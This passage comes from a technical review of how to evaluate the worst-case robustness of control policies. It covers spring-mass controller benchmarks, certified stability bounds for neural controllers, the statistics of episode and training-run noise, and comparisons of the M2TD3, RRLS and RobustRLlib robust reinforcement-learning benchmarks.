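If the spring's peak gain must not exceed 4, the stiffness must be at least 0.43, so the system tolerates a change of 57 percent. For a Hopper policy, the equivalent would be the largest percentage by which friction and mass could both vary before the average return fell below, say, 1,000. The tester would not have to choose the limits of Θ in advance. The tolerated set would also stop growing before it reached an environment where no policy could earn 1,000, since the tested policy would fail there too. But if the tester searched for failures and missed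 one, the tolerated set would look too large.

The answer also depends on the shape of the set. In the MathWorks example, 288 percent of the modelled uncertainty lets all three parameters vary by about 57.6 percent, so stiffness can be at most 1.576. For this controller, instability at high stiffness depends almost entirely on the stiffness divided by the product of the masses, and the loop becomes unstable when this ratio passes about 8.83. If both masses are at least 0.5, a stiffness of 2 gives a ratio of at most 8, so the loop is still stable. Scaling every range by the same percentage leaves out this part of the stable region.

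MathWorks also reports that widening the uncertainty range of either cart's mass by a quarter reduces the margin by 11.8 percent, while doing the same for the stiffness reduces it by 3 percent. If an engineer has time for only one more measurement, measuring a cart's mass is therefore more useful than measuring the stiffness.

### Ten controllers for two masses and a spring

Wie and Bernstein made the same kind of system a standard test, described in a 1992 paper. Two masses joined by a spring slide without friction, and the controller pushes one mass but measures the position of the other. In their first problem, the loop has to remain stable for any stiffness from 0.5 to 2 and, at the nominal values, settle within 15 seconds of a sudden push. Braatz and Morari, in *Robust Control for a Noncolocated Spring-Mass System*, used μ to account for the parameter variations directly when designing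 controllers for it.

Stengel and Marrison (1992), in *Robustness of Solutions to a Benchmark Control Problem*, compared ten controllers that other engineers had designed for the benchmark. They drew 20,000 random systems for each estimate and counted how many were unstable. They used three uncertainty sets:

- stiffness from 0.5 to 2;
- the same stiffness range, with each mass from 0.5 to 1.5;
- all of these, with uncertain damping, loop gain and actuator delay as well.

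The table shows six of the ten controllers, in order of gain margin.

| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Unstable: stiffness only | Unstable: stiffness and masses | Unstable: all six parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.1 dB | 58.7° | 0% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| F | 5.2 dB | 23.8° | 0% | 11.9% | 22.4% |
| I | 4.6 dB | 27.5° | 0% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| B | 3.3 dB | 26.8° | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
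| A | 2.6 dB | 26.7° | 16.0% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| J | 2.1 dB | 17.5° | 3.9% | 23.7% | 24.5% |

Controller F has the second-largest gain margin of the ten controllers, but it was unstable almost six times as often as controller B when all six parameters were uncertain. Stengel and Marrison concluded that gain and phase margins do not reliably predict the probability of instability. The margins guarantee stability only against changes in the loop's strength and timing, and a change in mass or stiffness alters how the loop responds across frequencies.

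These probabilities also show differences between controllers that a worst-case verdict omits. With stiffness and masses uncertain, all ten controllers were unstable in some sampled systems, so all ten fail in the worst case, but their probabilities of instability range from 0.4 to 23.7 percent. When only stiffness varied, six controllers had no failures in 20,000 draws. By the sample-size rule for random search, this gives 99 percent confidence that each is unstable in at most 0.023 percent of the range, but does not prove that any is stable throughout.

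Enlarging the uncertainty set can lower the probability that a controller misses its target, but it cannot improve the worst case. Controller A missed the 15-second settling target in 96 percent of draws from the second set and 79 percent of draws from the larger third set, probably because many of the added systems had more damping.

Despite the ten failures, one controller, the MathWorks design, can stabilise every system in the second set. The stiffness divided by the product of the masses ranges from 0.22 to 8 in that set. The whole set is therefore feasible if stability is the only requirement.

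This requires impractically large forces. The MathWorks controller amplifies very fast signals by a factor of up to 100 billion, so slight measurement noise would make it command enormous forces. Low control effort was one of the benchmark's design goals. Controller D, the most stable of the ten on the second set, had a peak command of 298 after a unit push, while Stengel and Marrison set the limit at 1. A real actuator would saturate, and the linear stability result would no longer apply. Feasibility therefore depends on which limits the model includes as well as on the range of parameters.

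Random testing also showed that light masses made instability more likely for every controller, so Stengel and Marrison suggested redesigning the controllers for nominal masses of 0.7 instead of 1.

### Certified bounds for neural-network controllers

The linear theory does not transfer directly to a neural network that controls a walking robot. In *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) argue that a single linear controller for many different uncertainties will inevitably be too cautious, and that effects such as backlash, the free play between gear teeth, violate the design method's assumptions.

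To get guarantees for neural controllers, researchers often use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to an energy. If this number falls along every path in a suitable region around the target, every path that starts there stays inside and approaches the target. To prove that the number falls, a program called a verifier uses a procedure called branch and bound. It divides the region into boxes and calculates a bound on the number's change in each one. If the bound for a box is inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again.

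The result can depend heavily on the method of proof. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) studied a pendulum with a small neural controller, four state variables in total and a bounded disturbance. They certified a region of starting angles and speeds that the pendulum would not leave and in which the amplification of disturbances would stay within a set limit.

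| Controller and method of proof | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial controller, matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Initial controller, branch and bound | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Controller and certificate trained together, branch and bound | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The first two rows describe the same controller and energy-like function. The older method replaces each nonlinear part with a simpler set of possible behaviours, and this alone makes the certified area 51 times smaller. A small certified region can therefore result from a weak proof rather than a weak controller.

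Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak also ran an adversarial search for violations by the trained controller. The largest region in which they found none had an area of 13.1, about 5 percent more than the certified 12.5. As with the bounds on μ, the gap between the two values shows how much is still unknown. In a second test, the force on the pendulum could differ from the command by up to 25 percent. The certified area was 8.1, and training and verification took 115 minutes.

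Larger systems take far longer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tested controllers on systems with 2 to 12 state variables. The table gives some of their results.

| System | State variables | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | Full proof of stability | Under 4 seconds |
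| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Full proof of stability | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that no path leaves a certain region | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million sampled paths all reached the target | No proof |

On the largest system, the quadrotor, a longer search could often still find states where the Lyapunov function did not fall as required. The quadrotor would not necessarily crash from those states, but the function could not serve as a proof. These systems also had no uncertain masses or friction coefficients. Each uncertain parameter would add another dimension for the verifier to divide into boxes.

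More recent work has the same limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers six systems with bounded disturbances and uses graphics processors to speed up verification, but the computation needed for branch and bound still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini also identify scale as the main obstacle to proofs about whole trajectories and note that such proofs have no standard benchmarks.

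Much faster tools can check a single decision, such as whether a robot ever drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. But Marzari and colleagues caution that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

A proof also applies only to the model that the verifier analysed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability test for a neural controller on a planar quadrotor. To make verification easier, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore covers only the approximation, and extending it to the original equations requires a separate bound on the approximation error.

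The Hopper is much more complex than the four-variable systems for which Li and colleagues and Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak obtained full proofs. Its policy observes 11 positions and velocities, and the forces on the robot change abruptly each time its foot strikes the ground. Even a proof that the robot never falls would guarantee only the bonus for staying upright, because it would not guarantee a minimum speed.

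## How many episodes and training runs does a worst-case score need?

Random variation between episodes lowers the expected worst-case score. Suppose a policy's true average return is exactly 1,000 in each of 1,000 test environments, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 200. If a tester runs five episodes in each environment, each average has a standard error of 200/√5, or about 89. The lowest of 1,000 normally distributed averages is, on average, about 3.24 standard errors below their mean, so the expected minimum is about 710, even though the true worst case is 1,000.

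The table gives the expected minimum for other test sizes.

| Episodes per environment | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 862 | 776 | 710 |
| 20 | 931 | 888 | 855 |
| 100 | 969 | 950 | 935 |

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to 10 points in the largest test would take about 4,200 episodes per environment.

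The error also grows with the variability of the policy's returns, which differs greatly between tasks. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully ran each trained policy for 256 episodes and measured the median distance of a return from the median return. For policies trained with SAC, this distance was 1.7 on the Ant with random starting states and 210 on HalfCheetah with noisy actions. If the returns were roughly normal and 1,000 equally hard environments were tested for five episodes each, the lowest average would fall below the true mean by about 4 points in the Ant task and 450 in the HalfCheetah task. Two policies with the same true worst case can therefore get very different scores if one's returns vary more from episode to episode.

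### Measuring the worst environment again

The remedy is to choose the worst environment with one batch of episodes and measure it with another:

1. Run a first batch in every environment.
2. Select the environment with the lowest average.
3. Run new episodes there and report only their average.

In the example, the new average has an expected value of 1,000 because the bad luck that led to the selection doesn't carry over. Rutherford and colleagues re-ran the worst levels in their CVaR test for the same reason.

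*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) analyses how to estimate the highest of several expected values, and its results apply to the lowest with the signs reversed. No estimator of the lowest expected score is unbiased in all cases. The lowest of several unbiased averages is too low on average, unless every truly worst environment is certain to have the lowest average. If one batch of episodes is used to select the environment and a fresh batch to estimate its score, the estimate is either correct on average or too high, because the first batch may select an environment that isn't the worst.

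The next table adds a case in which one of the 1,000 environments has a true average of 900 and the others stay at 1,000.

| True averages | First batch, episodes per environment | Expected minimum, first batch | Expected fresh average | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5 | 710 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 935 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One at 900 | 5 | 709 | 998 | 900 |
| One at 900 | 100 | 900 | 905 | 900 |

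With five episodes per environment, the first batch identifies the worst environment only about 2 percent of the time, so the fresh average almost always comes from a different one. With 100 episodes, the first batch identifies it about 95 percent of the time. Re-estimation removes the bias from selecting an environment whose first episodes happened to go badly, but it doesn't correct the selection when the first batch is too small to find the worst environment.

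The same effect appears when researchers select the best result. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to propose new learning algorithms and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its developers reran the selected algorithms and reported the new scores, which were lower on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071, and higher on the other two.

### Errors in opposite directions

Noise makes the first-batch minimum too low, while an incomplete search makes it too high, and these errors need not cancel. Suppose two policies both score 710 in the five-episode test. One has a true average return of 1,000 in every environment, so its score is 290 too low. The other also has a true average of 1,000 in the tested environments, but only 400 in a narrow range of friction values that the test missed, so its score is 310 too high.

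Running 100 episodes per environment raises both scores to about 935, which is closer to the true value for the good policy but further from it for the other. Adding environments may uncover worse conditions, but it also makes it more likely that some average will be low by chance. A drop in the score alone therefore doesn't show that a larger search found worse conditions. After re-estimation, the score is easier to interpret because both remaining errors make it too high on average.

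### Episodes, training runs and test environments

Even with a fixed training method, a worst-case score can vary because episodes differ by chance, separate training runs produce different policies, and another tester may draw different environments from Θ.

A worst-case score can depend heavily on which environments are tested. If Policy A returns 900 in 1 percent of Θ and at least 2,400 elsewhere, about 63 percent of testers who each draw 100 random environments will report 900. The rest will report 2,400 or more, however many episodes they run in each environment.

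Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the three sources in a gridworld where an agent has to pick up a red ball. The study compared a network with memory and one without, trained each 30 times, and ran every final policy three more times on 64 test maps. For R training runs, M maps and N episodes per map, the variance of the average score is

σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × map)/(RM) + σ²(episode)/(RMN) + σ²(map)/M.

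The run × map term covers maps that are unusually hard for a particular policy. The last term applies only to claims about maps outside the test set, since all methods share the same test maps.

For a single training run of the network without memory, tested once on each map, the first three terms are 0.0032, 0.0003 and 0.0021. The third term, episode noise, therefore accounts for 37 percent of the variance between runs. More episodes can remove it, but only more training runs can reduce the first and largest term. For new maps, the last term alone gives a margin of about ±7 percentage points, so with only 64 maps, no number of training runs could bring the margin down to ±5 points.

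The formula describes an average over maps, not a minimum. Averaging over 64 maps almost removes the run × map term, but a single map on which a policy does poorly can determine its worst-case score. Comparing worst-case scores may therefore require more training runs than comparing averages.

### The order of minimum and average

A tester with several training runs can take each policy's lowest score across environments and average those minimums, or average the policies' scores in each environment and take the lowest average. The two results can differ greatly.

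| | Slippery floor | High-friction floor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 900 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Run 2 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| **Average of the runs** | **1,500** | **1,550** | **1,500** |

The average of the two minima is 1,000, while the minimum of the averages is 1,500. The average of the minima can never be higher, because each run's return in any environment is at least that run's minimum. The average over runs in any environment, including the one with the lowest average, is therefore at least the average of the minima. The two numbers are equal only if one environment gives every run its minimum.

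The average of the minima, 1,000, suits someone who will train one policy and use it everywhere, because it estimates that policy's return in its own worst environment. The minimum of the averages, 1,500, is the training method's average return in the environment where that average is lowest. It suits a fleet in which each robot has a separately trained policy and the operator cares about total output in the worst conditions. Neither number measures how low the return can fall in an unlucky training run, which here is 900.

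Noise can widen the gap. If ten training runs all produce policies with a true average of 1,000 in each of 1,000 environments, and each policy runs five episodes per environment, taking each run's minimum and then averaging gives about 710. Averaging across runs before taking the minimum gives about 908, because each environment's average then uses 50 episodes. Switching from the first method to the second can therefore make a worst-case score appear to improve by almost 200 points when the policies are identical.

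### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval around the fresh average applies only to the environment that the first batch selected. Its upper end is also an upper limit for the worst case, because the true minimum can't exceed the expected return in any environment. For a lower limit, the tester can subtract the usual margin for a single environment from the lowest first-batch average. This margin doesn't need to grow with the number of environments, because the lowest average is never above the first-batch average of the truly worst environment.

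In the example with 100 episodes in each of 1,000 equal environments, the standard error is 20. A lower limit with a 2.5 percent chance of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 39 points, below the lowest first-batch average of about 935, which puts it at 896. With 100 fresh episodes averaging 1,000, the upper limit is 1,039. Together, the two limits form a 95 percent interval for the worst case among the tested environments, assuming the averages are roughly normal.

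The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, can fail badly for a minimum. It repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and recalculates the statistic each time. In the five-episode test, this would add more noise to averages that are already noisy, so the resampled minima would be centred near 600, far below the true 1,000.

The tester also needs a confidence interval across training runs, calculated from one re-estimated worst-case score per run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, gives the usual formula, in which the margin of error is the standard error multiplied by 4.303 for three runs or 2.262 for ten. If the scores have a standard deviation of 200 across runs, the margin is ±497 with three runs, ±143 with ten and ±75 with 30.

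These margins assume that results are roughly normally distributed across training runs, but often they are not. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 continuous-control tasks. Only about 32 percent of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution in a statistical test. Others were skewed or had two peaks. On one pendulum task, 30 percent of PPO runs failed, and their results fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

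Rare failures can make an interval both too high and too narrow. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5 percent of runs of the DQN algorithm did extremely badly. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance of including none of these failures, in which case the interval won't reflect them. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases and warn that even 30 can be too few.

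### Testing policies on the same random numbers

The technique of common random numbers tests two policies with the same starting postures and the same random pushes, so that part of the noise cancels when they are compared. Ouerdane and colleagues used it by generating a schedule of starting states and disturbances in advance and running every policy on it. The tester then analyses the difference between the policies in each matched episode.

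The gain from matching episodes depends on the correlation between the two policies' returns. If both have a standard deviation of 200 and the correlation is 0.8, the difference in return has a standard deviation of 126 for matched episodes and 283 for unmatched ones. An evaluation with unmatched episodes would therefore need five times as many to reach the same precision.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) paired whole training runs in an economic simulator by seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Runs with the same seed share their random draws. With 22 seeds for each of two tax policies, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039, and the correlation between paired runs was 0.963. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

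Training runs of different algorithms may have much less in common. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, both networks trained on the same 30 seeds, but the reported interval implies that the gap between them varied by about 12 percentage points from seed to seed, almost the same as if the runs had been unrelated. Pairing does no harm in such a case, but it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative, as Sharma notes.

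Worst-case scores limit the benefit further. When one policy does worst on a slippery floor and the other on a high-friction floor, the same starting posture and pushes can lead to quite different episodes.

### Interquartile means and performance profiles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) criticised comparisons that ignored the uncertainty from using only a few training runs. Its proposals included interquartile means and performance profiles, which researchers still use in 2026.

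An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight training runs have worst-case scores of 100, 150, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250. Their mean is 875 and their interquartile mean is 1,075. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one odd run, but here it removes both failed runs. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide an algorithm's real shortcomings. Applying it across environments would be worse, because it would discard the conditions a worst-case test is meant to find.

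A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible value. In this example, 100 percent of the runs score above 50, 75 percent above 500 and 37.5 percent above 1,100. The two failed runs account for the drop to 75 percent. Tanaka and Mahmood object that separate profiles for many tasks and algorithms are laborious to read, and they recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. Unlike a confidence interval, that range does not shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

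### How often a few runs give the wrong ranking

In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms 250 times for every combination of task and settings. They treated the ranking from all the runs as correct, then drew smaller samples of those runs to simulate 10,000 papers. The table shows how often a simulated paper ranked the algorithms incorrectly.

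| Training runs | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These errors include the effect of choosing each algorithm's best settings from the same few runs. When Patterson and colleagues instead used three runs per combination to choose one setting for all six tasks, then evaluated it with 250 runs, the overall ranking was correct in every simulated paper. This took about 1,760 hours of computing, less than the 2,210 hours for tuning each task separately with ten runs. The rankings are based on average performance on small tasks, so the percentages may not apply to worst-case scores on robots.

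In more recent results, too, the required number of training runs depends on the measure. For Reveron-Fonseca's success rates, detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points takes 3 pairs of training runs, a 10-point gap takes 11, and a 5-point gap takes 43. Testing each policy three times reduces the 43 pairs only to 36. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task, detecting a 10-point gap takes 93 pairs, because episode noise causes 76 percent of the variation.

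On one task in *RLDISCOVER*, each run either reached a return of about −130 or failed with −200. Three runs of one algorithm included two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten runs averaged −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20 percent, about 10 percent of three-run samples will contain at least two failures.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe robot control, uses ten runs because its intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. This is a reasonable compromise on computing time, but intervals narrow this way for almost any measure. Whether ten runs are enough depends on the size of the gap between the methods.

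### Splitting a fixed number of episodes

A tester with 10,000 episodes for one policy can run many episodes in each of a few environments, or a few episodes in each of many. The table's noise figures are based on equal true averages across environments and a standard deviation of 200 per episode. Its search figures are based on environments drawn at random from Θ.

| Environments × episodes each | Noise lowers the minimum by | Chance of missing the worst 1% of Θ |
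|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 50 | 37% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 205 | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 770 | Almost zero |

An even split is wasteful, because most environments are clearly not the worst after a few episodes. A better procedure spends the episodes in stages:

1. **Measure the noise.** Run 20 episodes in each of 20 environments to estimate the standard deviation per episode (400 episodes).
2. **Reserve the final measurement.** For a standard deviation of 200 and a margin of ±20, this takes about 400 episodes.
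3. **Choose the number of environments by coverage.** The sampling rule for 99 percent coverage with 99 percent confidence requires 459 random draws.
4. **Screen them.** Run 12 episodes in each (5,508 episodes) and keep the tenth with the lowest averages.
5. **Narrow the list.** Run 80 new episodes in each of the 46 that remain (3,680 episodes) and select the one with the lowest new average.
6. **Measure it again.** Run the 400 reserved episodes there and report their average with its interval.

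This uses 9,988 episodes. The screening keeps an environment 200 points worse than all the others about 98 percent of the time, but keeps one only 100 points worse about 67 percent of the time. If differences of 100 points matter, the tester should keep more environments after screening or run more episodes during it.

If there are several training runs, the tester should repeat steps 4 to 6 for each policy on the same list of environments, since the worst environment may differ between policies. If the final scores differ between runs by much more than their episode margins, the remaining computing time is better spent training more policies. If the episode margins account for most of the difference, running more episodes per policy will help more.

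## What have benchmark comparisons found?

Training for the worst case sometimes gives a policy a much higher worst-case score than domain randomization does. On most of the tasks researchers have tested, though, the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, and domain randomization usually has the better average score. Only two of the four main benchmarks report a minimum over environments, so there is less evidence about worst-case performance than the number of benchmarks suggests.

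### The protocol from the M2TD3 paper

The usual procedure for scoring simulated robots goes back to *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, the 2022 paper that introduced M2TD3. Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots by varying one, two or three parameters of each, such as friction and body masses. For each method and task, they did the following:

1. Train ten policies, for 2 million simulator steps with one varying parameter, 4 million with two and 5 million with three.
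2. Take ten equally spaced values of each parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 environments.
3. Run each policy for 30 episodes in each environment, with the parameters fixed during an episode, and average the returns.
4. Record the policy's lowest environment average as its worst-case score, and the mean over all environments as its average score.
5. Average both scores over the ten policies.

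The published worst-case score is therefore an average of minima. Nothing in the procedure removes infeasible environments.

M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst θ. At each update, it trains the policy against the candidate with the lowest predicted return and adjusts only that candidate, to lower its predicted return further. It replaces any candidate that is too close to another or is seldom the worst with a random one. Several candidates help because a policy that learns to cope with one bad environment may get worse in another. On a pendulum task with varying pole mass, M2TD3 had a worst-case score of 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are about 90 to 130, so only the difference between one and ten is reasonably clear.

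### What M2TD3 gained and what it cost

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomization had the higher average score on 13. In worst-case score, M2TD3 led by more than two standard errors of the difference on seven tasks and domain randomization did on one, so the other 11 are undecided.

The table gives six of the tasks. DR stands for domain randomization.

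| Robot and varied parameters | DR, average | M2TD3, average | DR, worst | M2TD3, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two masses | 6,320 | 5,440 | 1,640 | 4,130 |
| Inverted pendulum, two masses | 918 | 613 | 57 | 356 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 5,930 | 3,890 | 3,190 | 3,140 |
| Hopper, friction and torso mass | 1,890 | 2,510 | 468 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah, friction, narrower range | 8,110 | 6,000 | 6,760 | 5,270 |
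| Hopper, friction, narrower range | 3,440 | 2,960 | 3,420 | 2,880 |

On the Ant, M2TD3's average return was 880 points lower than the other method's, but its worst-case return was 2,490 points higher. For an operator who cares only about expected return, M2TD3 is the better choice only if the probability of facing the worst environment, rather than a random one from the grid, is above 880/(880 + 2,490), or 26 percent. This assumes that both methods have the same worst environment. An operator who must avoid very low returns would choose M2TD3 even if that probability were much smaller.

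The trade-off does not always occur. On the HalfCheetah with varying friction, M2TD3 lost about 2,000 points of average return with no improvement in the worst case. On the Hopper with two varying parameters, it did better on both measures. It also did better on both with a pendulum when only the pole mass varied. Domain randomization performed well with most poles but badly with light ones, so its worst-case score was 318, compared with 822 for M2TD3. Their average scores were closer, at 932 for domain randomization and 966 for M2TD3.

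With the narrower ranges, domain randomization scored higher on both measures. Its average and worst-case returns on the Hopper differ by only 20 points in this setting, so a policy trained for the average had almost nothing left to gain in the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that max-min training is less stable and ended with a poorer policy overall. A perfect max-min optimiser could not have a lower worst-case score than domain randomization, so the weakness is in the training procedure, not the objective.

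SoftM2TD3, a softened version of M2TD3, puts less weight on the worst case to improve average performance. It still had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on nine of the 19 tasks, so optimizing strictly for the worst case did not consistently produce better worst-case scores.

### The underlying algorithm mattered as much as the robust method

TD3 is an improved version of an older learning algorithm, DDPG. Tanabe and colleagues tested their worst-case training method with both. On the Ant task with one varying mass, its worst-case score was 3,840 with TD3 and 1,280 with DDPG. Domain randomization with TD3 scored 3,510 on the same task. Changing the learning algorithm therefore changed the score by 2,560 points, compared with 330 for replacing worst-case training with domain randomization.

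The DDPG version can be compared more fairly with two other methods that also used DDPG. One was RARL, which trains the policy and an adversary in turn. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it so that the adversary chose θ. Its policies failed on the Ant even on average, with a return of −820. Tanabe and colleagues argue that such alternating training can diverge because each side overadjusts to the other's latest update.

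The other competing method, M3DDPG, is trained for a θ that can change at every step. It had a lower worst-case score than the DDPG version of M2TD3 on 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with varying friction, M3DDPG scored −130 and the DDPG version of M2TD3 scored 2,240. These tests kept θ fixed, so M3DDPG was trained for a stronger adversary than the tests included.

### RRLS: five methods on five robots

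Zouitine and colleagues turned this protocol into a public test suite, RRLS, in 2024. It has 17 sets of parameter ranges for six robots, with one to three parameters in each set, and six further sets in which outside forces act on the robot. The published comparison covers the three-parameter sets for every robot except the pendulum. The researchers trained each method ten times for 5 million steps and ran five episodes in each environment of the grid.

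The study compared standard TD3, trained only at the default parameters, with domain randomization (also built on TD3), M2TD3, RARL, and NR-MDP, in which an adversary alters the policy's actions.

The table gives averages over the five robots on the scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The number after ± is the standard deviation across training runs, also averaged over the robots.

| Method | Worst case | Average |
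|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 leads domain randomization by 0.48 in the worst case, which is less than half the spread of either method. Most of that spread comes from a single robot, the humanoid that has to stand up, where the standard deviations are 3.32 and 4.10. The unscaled returns for each robot therefore show more clearly which differences are real. The mean of ten training runs has a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation, and by that measure:

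- M2TD3 clearly beats domain randomization in the worst case only on the Ant. On the Walker its lead is just under two standard errors, and on the other three robots the methods are within one.
- M2TD3 clearly beats standard TD3 and RARL in the worst case on every robot except the humanoid.
- Domain randomization clearly beats M2TD3 on average on the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On the other two robots the averages are too close to separate.

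Averaging over robots also hides opposite results on different robots. RARL did clearly better than domain randomization on the Ant, by 960 to 20, and clearly worse on the HalfCheetah and the Walker, but its average of 0.33 looks only slightly worse than domain randomization's 0.52. (One sentence in the paper reverses this pattern, but both of its tables of worst-case scores show the pattern given here.) NR-MDP's average of −0.58 comes mostly from the humanoid, and its average over the other four robots is −0.18.

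On the HalfCheetah, as on the Hopper, RARL's average return over the set was clearly below that of ordinary TD3 (207 against 2,351). RARL's worst-case return was higher than TD3's (−212 against −546) but still a failure. Zouitine and colleagues take such results as a sign that robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

### The same ranking in two studies

Because Zouitine and colleagues took their parameter ranges from the M2TD3 work, their results partly repeat the earlier ones. The table compares the worst-case scores on the three-parameter tasks.

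| Robot | M2TD3, 2022 | DR, 2022 | M2TD3, RRLS | DR, RRLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | −320 | 2,323 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 930 | 1,090 | 2,032 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 284 | 210 | 274 | 245 |
| Humanoid | 62,000 | 54,100 | 71,901 | 64,887 |
| Walker | 1,940 | 1,320 | 2,214 | 1,318 |

In both studies, M2TD3 is ahead on the same four robots and domain randomization is slightly ahead on the HalfCheetah. On the Walker, neither study alone is conclusive, but together they make M2TD3's lead fairly convincing. Its leads on the Hopper and humanoid remain uncertain even with 20 training runs per method.

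The two studies' returns agree less well. M2TD3 scored 100 on the Ant in Tanabe and colleagues' 2022 study and 2,323 in Zouitine and colleagues' study, which used Tanabe and colleagues' code for the method. If both studies used the same ranges, the 2022 score was far below what a policy could achieve in those environments. A low worst-case score may therefore result from poor training even when it looks like a sign of an impossible environment.

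On the Hopper, both methods had worst-case returns below 300 in both studies. Standing still for a full episode would have earned almost 1,000, so these policies fell early in their worst environments. Neither paper estimates the best return achievable in those environments, so the results don't show whether a better policy could have stayed upright.

### Robust-Gymnasium covers more disturbances but does not look for a minimum

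*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of tasks and disturbances. It has more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, tasks with safety limits and teams of several agents. A disturbance can alter what the policy observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment itself. It may be random noise, a deliberate attack or a change in the robot's body or surroundings, and it may occur at every step or only occasionally.

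In most of the benchmark's experiments, Gu and colleagues measure robustness by performance in the original deployment environment, though they mention CVaR and worst-case performance as alternatives. The usual score is therefore a mean return under one chosen disturbance, or after training with it, without a search for the worst θ.

The results can instead show which kinds of disturbance harm which methods. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah policies. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most for policies trained without noise. In another, a language model received a description of the Ant task with the current state and reward, and supplied false observations to the policy. These lowered the return more than uniform random noise from the same range. The language model is a kind of adversary, but it is unknown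 how close it came to the most harmful observations.

In one comparison, a safe-learning method called PCRPO performed better on a walking robot when it trained and ran with noise than without. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance in training can improve overall performance, which is also part of the case for domain randomization.

### RobustRLlib: a lead that shrinks as conditions get harder

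Chen and colleagues released the largest comparison, RobustRLlib, in October 2026. It tests 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under 273 configurations of changed conditions. The researchers trained most of the algorithms five times and ran 20 episodes per configuration. The comparison does not include M2TD3.

In 220 of the configurations, a single factor, such as gravity, the robot's build or the strength of its motors, differs from its default. Chen and colleagues sorted these configurations into four levels of severity. For the three running and hopping robots, the mildest level changes a factor by 10 percent and the most severe by 40 percent. They rescaled returns so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference performances, often those of a random policy and an expert policy.

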